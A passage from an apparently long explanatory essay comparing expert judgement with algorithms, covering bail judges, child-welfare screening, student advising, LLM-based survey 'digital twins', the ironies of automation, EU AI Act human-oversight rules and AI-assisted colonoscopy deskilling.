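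The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Only 5 per cent would have done better than a more sophisticated algorithm using the same facts, so some judges were ahead only because the city's formula was simple. The results for individual judges are too uncertain to identify the best ones. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, which suggests that their success was not all luck.

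### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues looked for the cause by dividing the judges into a group that probably did worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, overrode the algorithm about equally often, and responded in much the same way to the facts it used. The one clear difference in their backgrounds was that former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

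The economists then trained a program to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. Like Goldberg's clinicians, the weaker judges did worse than the program that imitated them. The better judges did better than theirs, so they were probably using something that the program lacked.

Additional information often distracted the weaker judges. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while already awaiting trial for something else, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, though those defendants had no connection with that case. The better judges showed no clear change. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows that the weaker judges' largest drop was about 12 points, two shifts after the violent case.

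In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges also ordered treatment or supervision more often and required money bail less often. If the treatment or supervision prevented offences, part of their success came from those orders rather than from more accurate predictions.

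The better judges had little chance to observe a defendant's manner before deciding, because judges in this city generally made their decisions before the hearing, from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Besides the algorithm's scores, the report described the charges in detail and stated where the defendant lived. It could also include concerns from a pretrial officer, such as evidence of mental illness. Much of what the economists call "private information" was therefore in the report, which a language model could read in full. The algorithm lacked this information only because its designers had not included it.

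Giving the algorithm more of the details that judges see would not necessarily make it as good as the best judges. Angelova and colleagues turned many of the report's details into data and added them to the program that imitated the better judges. These details explained hardly any of the better judges' 1.5-point advantage over the algorithm, though the estimates are imprecise. The rest may have come from tacit knowledge of which details mattered together, but it could also have come from details that the economists did not code or from the treatment orders.

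### Catching a wrong score

The bail judges usually did harm by overriding an algorithm that worked as intended. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what people did when an algorithm malfunctioned. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, using public records about the family, including earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice and mental health services.

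When the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18 on this scale, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The screener then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

A technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs by making database queries return zero for certain facts, as if the events had never happened. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were wrong enough to change whether a case received the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had been given. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

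The screeners resemble the nurse who rejected a test strip's result because the baby in front of her looked ill. They could notice when the score didn't fit because they heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and could open the public records themselves. If a file showed an earlier investigation and the score was surprisingly low, a screener could suspect an error without any special intuition. A second program that checked the inputs might have caught the error too. The study is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but it does not show that they predict harm to children better than the tool does when it works.

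### When the decision changes the outcome

The swap test assumes that the expert's judgement does not affect what happens next. That is true of a weather forecast, but many professionals make judgements to change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examine this problem using records from a trial at Georgia State University. Software flagged students who might be in academic trouble, and five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with students in the programme. After each meeting, the adviser recorded which of 20 possible actions they had taken, such as correcting the student's timetable, and sometimes added a note.

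Suppose that an adviser recommends tutoring to students at random, and that tutoring works. Among students with identical data, those who received the recommendation will get better grades. The swap test will then give a positive result, although the adviser knew nothing special about any of them. Schechtman and colleagues therefore set three conditions for what they call expertly targeted action:

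- The action improves the student's result.
- The adviser chose it because of something missing from the algorithm's data.
- It helps this student more because of that missing fact.

They prove that data on students' recorded characteristics, advisers' actions and later results cannot establish all three, because different causes can produce the same data, so a positive swap test is only a first step.

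In the university's data, five of the 20 actions passed this first step, and those five made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did. Three of the five were associated with lower grades. One of these was telling a student to make an appointment, which advisers mostly did when someone had missed a meeting or not arranged one. The advice probably didn't harm these students, who were already in difficulty. Recommending a timetable was associated with returning the next term, but students who ask about next term's classes usually intend to come back anyway.

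The matching was also fairly loose. Schechtman and colleagues paired students on facts known at enrolment, such as school grades and family finances. An adviser could therefore pass the test by checking last term's results, which an algorithm could also use.

The advisers' notes reveal more than the statistics. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another was at college mainly because of pressure from their father, so the adviser looked for classes that might inspire the student. A third was sorting out a refund that had gone to the wrong bank. Advisers also used their judgement about what students told them. One adviser agreed that a student struggling with mathematics should drop the course and take it in the summer. Another student just wanted a break from mathematics, and the adviser urged them to take it on time.

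Most of the facts in these notes are explicit, since an adviser wrote them down in a sentence or two. Some, such as credits earned elsewhere or a late placement result, just filled gaps in the university's records. It is harder to write down how an adviser decided that one student needed relief and another needed a push.

### If the machine hears the conversation

The algorithms in these studies worked from fixed lists of facts. A language model can also take in a doctor's notes, a bail report or the transcript of a conversation with a student, so it could use much of what the experts knew, including the blood thinners and the wrong bank. The studies show that experts can have an advantage over an algorithm with particular data, which is a much weaker claim than saying no machine could have the same knowledge.

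Researchers could use the swap test to find out how much of the advantage remains. They could not match patients on every word of a transcript, because no two conversations are the same. But Alur and colleagues point out that *X* can be an algorithm's prediction instead of the data behind it, and they tried this by pairing patients with the same total Glasgow-Blatchford score. In 500 such pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions made the results worse in 21 and better in 3.

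The same method would work for a language model that had read each patient's conversation with the physician. Researchers would pair patients whom the model rated equally likely to need treatment, then swap the physicians' decisions within each pair. If swapping no longer made the decisions worse, the physicians' earlier advantage probably came from facts in the conversation. If swapping still made them worse, the physicians might have noticed something the words left out, such as how pale a patient looked. They might also have used the words better than the model did, and a stronger model could use them just as well.

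Such a test would still rely on a physician to hold the conversation. A system working alone would have to know to ask about blood thinners, and patients would have to answer honestly. Schechtman and colleagues accept that language models could gather some of what advisers learn, but think students may reveal sensitive matters only to someone they have a relationship with. One student in the notes was staying with friends and relatives because the family had no permanent home. A student might tell an adviser this but not want it in a permanent record, and the university would then have to choose between the student's privacy and a better prediction.

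## Do simulated populations match real ones?

Researchers test a simulated population by asking simulated and real people the same questions and comparing their answers. The easiest test is whether the overall percentages match. A harder test is whether each simulated person answers like the real person it is modelled on. Researchers can also check whether each real respondent's full set of answers resembles that of anyone in the simulated population.

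### The overall percentages

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four attempts to reproduce the results of Verasight, the polling company that published the study. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to want simulations to fail. The first three attempts mostly went badly. In the third, a model answered 52 questions on subjects such as health care and education, and its percentages were off by an average of 14.5 points.

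For the fourth attempt, the researchers tried to build the best simulation they could. They took 1,000 adult citizens from census records, which give age, income and place of residence but not politics. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 of Verasight's real respondents filled in each person's likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then used each profile to estimate how likely that person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions. The researchers weighted the results as they would weight a poll.

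They measured error as the average gap across the possible answers. For example, if 40 per cent of real people approve, 55 per cent disapprove and 5 per cent don't know, a simulation that gives 42, 52 and 6 has an error of 2 points. These are some of the results:

| Question | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Approval of new tariffs | 5.3 |
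| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Willingness to consider a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Choice between tax cuts and social spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| Average of all 16 questions | 6.6 |

A real poll also has some error, because of who happens to be in the sample. To measure this error, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 real respondents at random from their data. The simulation was about as accurate as such a poll on presidential approval and the vote for Congress. But pollsters ask these two questions constantly, so the model had thousands of published results to learn from, and few clients need another estimate. The strike in Venezuela, by contrast, took place after the model was trained.

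The errors were larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated members of each party were too evenly divided. Errors of this kind can cancel out in the total. Suppose 90 per cent of Republicans and 10 per cent of Democrats support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A simulation that puts support at 75 and 25 per cent gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right but is 15 points out for each party.

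Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Asking the model to reason through each profile before answering cut the error more, from about 8.0 to 6.7. Adding a summary of current news made most answers worse, because the model treated the summary as guidance on how everyone should answer, which made the simulated people more alike.

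The language model caused only part of the error. The guessed party affiliations and other attitudes differed from the real figures by about 3.6 points, and Morris and colleagues attribute only the remaining 3 points or so to GPT-5.4. Errors don't add up that neatly, but a firm that already had its customers' real attitudes on file could probably do better. The instructions also gave the model rates for "don't know" answers, such as 18 to 35 per cent on obscure policies. If those rates were wrong for a question, the simulated percentages would have been wrong too.

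### Individual people

A simulation can produce the right percentages for a group without correctly predicting any particular person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested predictions about individuals by going back to the people behind Twin-2K-500, the public collection of digital twins built from questionnaires. They ran 19 preregistered studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 of the original participants took part in at least one. They then put the same questions to the participants' twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Many of the studies used new material, so the model could not simply repeat published findings.

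The researchers also ran the test with less information about each person:

| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, so random answers score 0.629. The full twins scored only 0.002 more than twins built from 14 demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance, and only 0.014 more than a model given no information about the person. The full twins' average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the real average. Peng and colleagues calculate that a researcher would get a similarly accurate average by surveying roughly ten people.

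The correlation is higher when people who give high answers have twins that also give high answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 if there is no such relationship. The personal data made a clearer difference on this measure, but a correlation of 0.20 is still low, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

Accuracy and correlation can diverge because twins may rank people correctly while getting their answers wrong. Suppose two people of the same age, sex and income rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might give 3 for both, while full twins might give 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins show who feels less in control. On a real outcome of this kind, full twins raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.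 A company might therefore learn more from twins about which customers are keenest on a product than about how keen they are.

Peng and colleagues also tested other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. These figures may be out of date, because the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of those tested, and the interview-based twins that Park and colleagues built improved with a newer model.

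### Two kinds of correlation

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for those interview-based twins, but they compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues compared answers to each question across many people.

The first method usually gives a higher figure because people agree about a lot. Suppose most people rate the importance of family at around 9 out of 10, work at around 6 and politics at around 2. If a program answers 9, 6 and 2 for everyone, its answers across the three questions will correlate strongly with those of nearly every person. But its answers to any single question won't correlate with people's real answers, because it gives the same answer for everyone.

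Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations across questions and across people for the same twins, using the Twin-2K-500 data and several newer models. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Researchers usually need the correlation across people, because they want to know who will vote for a candidate or who will buy a product.

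### How the twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins were too similar to one another. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's did.
- **Stereotyping.** The full twins relied heavily on demographic facts despite having hundreds of other answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by 0.13 on average from those of the demographic twins and by 0.25 from those of the real people.
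- **Representation bias.** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological biases.** The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were also more willing to accept hiring by algorithm.
- **Hyper-rationality.** The twins had too much knowledge and made too few mistakes. In a new experiment on default options, they did not show people's usual tendency to stay with the default. They did show it strongly in a well-known older experiment, which the model had probably met in training.

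Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson had already found the first two faults in models that were given only an identity. Adding a long personal record did not fix either fault. The fifth fault can be very large. When Zhang and Ma gave their simulated twins a scenario about a vaccine, between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent refused it, depending on the model, whereas about 45 per cent of people typically do.

### Whole respondents

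A simulation can get the percentages right on every question and still combine the answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose five real people rate, from 0 to 10, how much they want higher taxes and how much they want more spending on hospitals. Those who want one also want the other, so their answers are (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5), (7, 7) and (9, 9). Five simulated people answer (1, 9), (3, 7), (5, 5), (7, 3) and (9, 1). Each question gets the same five ratings from both groups, but the more a simulated person wants hospital spending, the less they want higher taxes.

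Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that detects this. The distance between two people is their average difference per question, as a share of the scale. Between (1, 1) and (1, 9), the differences are 0 and 0.8, so the distance is 0.4. For each real person, the researchers find the nearest simulated person and the nearest other real person:

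| Real person | Distance to nearest other real person | Distance to nearest simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (3, 3) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (5, 5) | 0.2 | 0 |
| (7, 7) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (9, 9) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

They then take the 95th percentile of each column, which is the distance that 95 per cent of people fall within. This concentrates on the people whom the simulation covers worst without letting one very odd person decide the result. The respondent coverage gap is the ratio of the two:

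gap = 95th percentile of distances to the nearest simulated person / 95th percentile of distances to the nearest other real person

In the example, the gap is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. A simulation as good as a fresh sample of real people would have a gap of about 1.

Kumagae and Kaneko applied the measure to 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They gave each of six language models a simulated person's traits, such as sex and age, and up to three of the answers the model had already given for that person. They compared the models with three statistical methods. Independent sampling picks each answer at random in the proportions that real people gave, regardless of the simulated person's other answers. A latent class model assumes two types of people and samples from each. A Gaussian copula also accounts for how strongly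 the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

| Source of respondents | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Latent classes | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent sampling | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

All six models did worse than sampling each trait independently, a method that can easily produce an atheist who prays every day. Three models mostly produced typical people and missed the unusual ones. On the election survey, the other three produced people unlike anyone in the real sample.

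The comparison favours the statistical methods, because the researchers had fitted them to real answers from the groups being simulated, whereas the models were given only traits. Fitting the methods to one set of people and testing them on another changed the results little, except that one model then did as well as independent sampling on the election survey. Kumagae and Kaneko also corrected the models' answers so that the percentages on each question matched the real ones. The models then did better than independent sampling but still worse than the latent classes and the copula, so wrong percentages explained only part of their poor performance.

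Simulating more people narrowed the gap slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at this size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent sampling had almost reached 1. Most of the six models were small or cheap. The stronger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did marginally better than independent sampling on the election survey, but no model beat the copula in any setting.

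These simulated people were not twins, so a fuller record of each person might have helped. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used fuller records from a Dutch panel that surveys the same households repeatedly. They gave models people's background details and earlier answers, and had the models predict answers from 2023 onwards. The overall spread of answers became more realistic. But when the researchers grouped people with similar answers, the groups based on simulated answers hardly resembled those based on real ones. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match, almost every version scored about 0 on the panel's regular surveys, and the best scored 0.13.

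This matters to a company that sorts its customers into types, or to a hospital that wants to know whether the parents who distrust its doctors are also the ones who don't visit. Anyone who needs only a single percentage can ignore it.

### How many real interviews can twins save?

Twins might still supplement a survey even if they cannot replace it. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, does this safely by treating a twin's answer as a prediction and using real answers to correct it.

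Suppose a pollster has twins of 100,000 people and questions 500 of the real people, chosen at random. Among those 500, support for a policy is 62 per cent in the twins' answers but 52 per cent in the people's own answers, so the twins overstate it by 10 points. If support is 60 per cent across all the twins, the corrected estimate is 50 per cent. Subtracting the 10 points removes the twins' average bias, whatever its size, but the correction is uncertain because it comes from only 500 people.

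When the twins are poor, the pollster should rely on them less. The full method therefore multiplies their answers by a weight, *λ*:

estimate = *λ* × (average of the twins' answers) + average of (*Y* − *λŶ*) among the real respondents

Here *Y* is a person's answer and *Ŷ* is the twin's. If *λ* is 0, the twins drop out and the result is an ordinary poll. With a very large number of twins, the first term has almost no sampling error, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much *Y* − *λŶ* varies from person to person. At the best choice of *λ*, its variance is

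(1 − *ρ*²) × variance of *Y*

where *ρ* is the correlation across people between real answers and twins' answers. The pollster can therefore reach the same precision with a fraction *ρ*² fewer interviews. With Peng and colleagues' average correlation of 0.20, the saving is 0.04, or 4 per cent, so 960 interviews would do the work of 1,000. Halving the number of interviews would take a correlation of about 0.71.

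The saving can be larger than four per cent. On the question about lack of control, where the correlation was 0.555, the same formula gives 31 per cent. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the long questionnaires used to build the twins. Saving 40 short interviews would be worthwhile only if the pollster could use the same twins in many surveys.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that savings are often even smaller in experiments. The researchers reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each of which had given two groups of people different versions of a task. The relevant correlation is between twins' and people's answers within each group, because a twin that reproduces only the average difference between the groups does not help predict which people will answer above or below their own group's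 average.

The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, which would save less than a tenth of 1 per cent of interviews. The highest was 0.26, which would save 6.7 per cent. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described in another way. The twins reproduced the effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 among people, but the correlation within groups was 0.003. These twins would have saved no interviews, though they would have seemed successful to anyone who looked only at the average effect.

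The researchers then considered a study that has recruited only 90 per cent of its planned participants. Twins can make up the shortfall only if *ρ*² exceeds 0.10, which requires a correlation of at least 0.32. None of the 12 experiments had a high enough correlation, and the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 repetitions of each experiment at its actual size.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues also tested twins on partisan attitudes, where they should do better because the profiles included the most important fact about each person, their party. Real Democrats and Republicans had rated each other's parties and guessed how the other side would rate theirs. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. The largest gain in precision was 6.9 per cent, and the researchers achieved it only by setting *λ* with the complete human sample. When they estimated *λ* from smaller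 samples, as a real study would have to, adding the predictions often made the results less precise.

Twins can therefore supplement human data only to a limited extent. Corrected in this way, they do little harm if the human sample is large enough to weight them well, but they save few interviews. The calculation does not apply to pilot tests, which do not need a precise estimate.

### Lack of experience or lack of data?

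The respondent coverage gap does little to support critics who might blame these failures on the models' lack of lived experience, such as worrying about a hospital bill. A Gaussian copula has no lived experience either, but it matched the real respondents better than any of the models did because it had real people's answers.

*Answering the persona, not the person* helps to separate data that a model lacks from data that it misuses. It described 14,000 Europeans by 31 facts each, including their country, their circumstances and how much they valued things such as tradition or adventure. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, used these profiles to answer 15 questions on topics including trust and immigration. Their answers correlated with the real people's answers at 0.28 and 0.26. A simple regression on the same facts, fitted to other respondents' answers, reached 0.44.

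The facts in the profiles were therefore enough for a correlation of 0.44, and the models fell short because they used those facts badly. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that a profile shifted the models' answers two to three times as much as it shifted people's. The models gave roughly the typical answer for a person of that kind, but real people often depart from it. Better training could reduce this fault, since the regression avoided it with no experience of life, though it had learned from thousands of real answers to the same questions. Getting beyond 0.44 would take a better way of combining the 31 facts or more facts about each person, and some of the remaining variation is probably chance.

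Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a different result. They gave a conventional machine-learning program the same 500 answers the twins had, plus up to 650 other people's real answers to the question it was tested on. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation was not much lower, so most of their shortfall in that study must come from information missing from the 500 survey answers, or from people being hard to predict.

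Jia and colleagues' results look more favourable to the critics. Their simulated people matched real ones best on family, politics and religion, and worst on social integration, leisure and personality, which the researchers describe as depending more on lived experience and self-assessment. However, they attribute the weaker matches to a lack of data, and think such answers are hard to predict unless the person's history contains closely related evidence. Marriage and children appear in a person's background record, and political values change slowly, so earlier answers reveal them. Loneliness may not appear anywhere unless someone has asked about it.

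Some results support this explanation. When Jia and colleagues searched each person's history for answers relevant to the question, the spread of predicted answers came closer to the real one than with background details alone. With GPT-5.4, however, this raised the share of exactly correct answers only from 51 to 53 per cent. Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted personality almost as well from a few closely related answers as from a person's whole record, and much worse from demographic facts. A model can thus make some use of experiences people have recorded, but neither study shows that it could make full use of them.

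A direct test would compare the model with people who have the same information. Researchers could interview parents whose babies had spent weeks in intensive care, then ask them new questions about how the ward should be run. The model would try to predict each parent's answers from the interview transcript, as would a group of other parents who had been through the same thing and a group of parents who had not. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts to predict the average results of five experiments, which is a different task from predicting a particular person's answers.

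If the model did as well as the experienced parents, the transcript would have been enough, and the earlier failures would seem to come from a lack of data. If both groups of parents beat the model, it would more likely be because the model uses the transcript badly. The critics would have the most support if the experienced parents beat both the model and the other parents.

Even then, the experienced parents might have known facts that the transcript left out, such as that the last bus leaves before evening visiting ends. The researchers could go through some of the predictions with them, as Klein's colleagues did with the nurses, write down what the parents had relied on and give it to the model. If the model then predicted as well as the parents, it had been missing information that the transcript left out. If it did not, either the parents' knowledge was partly tacit or the model still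 could not use what they had said. Giving the same notes to the inexperienced parents would help to show which.

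## Does using AI wear away the skill that oversight needs?

The nurse who rejected a test strip's reading could tell from looking at the baby that the reading was wrong. People learn to do this through practice, which they lose when a machine does the looking for them. Experienced nurses might then get worse at it, and new ones might never become good at it. The hospital might end up with nobody who can tell when the machine is wrong, even though someone there would still have the power to correct it.

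### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She wrote that engineers often regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks that engineers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

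Taking over is hard for someone out of practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner. They may not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own correction. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so only when something has gone wrong.

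Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which a classroom can't replace. Those who ran plants manually used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to a sudden emergency doesn't have that feel. Written procedures don't solve this, because they can't cover every fault. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

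The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge wrote that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A plant could therefore run safely for years while the people able to take over in an emergency retired.

Monitoring is also hard, because people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. And because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator, it is unclear when the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".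 She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need rescuing, may need the most spending on operator training.

About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### A person in charge of the machine

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to companies where AI agents do office work and a person steps in if something goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026) make a similar argument about software in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Engineers can check AI-written code only if they can read it and find the errors, and this gets harder as AI systems become more capable. Unlike Bainbridge's control-room operators, who had learned their trade before automation arrived, a programmer who starts work today may use AI from the first day.

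European Union law relies on human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose whom to hire. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behaviour
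- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, the law requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for police and border control.

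These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act, including hiring. For systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

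Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether overseers could still do the work themselves. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. For example, it is much harder for an inspector to confirm that an overseer would know when to press a stop button than to confirm that the button works.

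An overseer might fail for several reasons. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for an expert who stops practising and gets worse, and "never-skilling" for a novice who never becomes good. An overseer may also have the skill but defer to the machine anyway. Each problem needs its own test. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people's unaided work with their own earlier work, and never-skilling by comparing beginners who learned with AI with those who learned without it. They can detect deference by having the machine give wrong answers and checking whether people accept them in cases they would have judged correctly alone.

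### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

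After the software was introduced, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others as part of a larger trial, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction because the doctors were still getting used to the software. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

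| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection of adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before.

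The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate as before (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight afterwards. The decline therefore seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths, though cancers and advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

### What else changed that winter

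A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from anything else that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex only partly corrects for these differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

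The results with the software on are also hard to interpret. Detection was 25.3 per cent, higher than on days without it but below the original 28.4 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. The doctors may have got worse, with the software making up about half of the loss. Or the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without the software.

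Chance may have exaggerated some of the declines. The highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 percentage points, while the two rates that started at about 22 per cent fell much less. A centre that has an unusually good autumn by chance will probably do less well in winter, regardless of its equipment. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain why the highest rates fell furthest, but it doesn't easily explain why the rates fell at all four centres.

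A comparison group would have helped show whether the software caused the fall. If the rate had also fallen from about 28 to 22 per cent that winter at similar centres without the software, the software would be an unlikely cause. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a time with the software and for a time without it, in random order.

Even if the software did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him and that he also suspected over-reliance. A change in attention might reverse within days, but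 the study did not follow the doctors after a longer break from the software.

### The replies

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued against doctors retreating from AI. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a reliable tool does it and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They think this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

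Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, whose letter appeared alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, were more worried. They cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, and suggested that doctors were looking for the software's markings instead of polyps. They were especially concerned about trainees, who might never learn to search properly. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that new trials must determine whether the effect is real.

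Okumura and colleagues reported a more encouraging result from Japan, where one hospital put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Over that time, endoscopists' detection rates improved even when they worked without it, particularly among the better endoscopists. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But a letter of February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the same study found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without the software than with it. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

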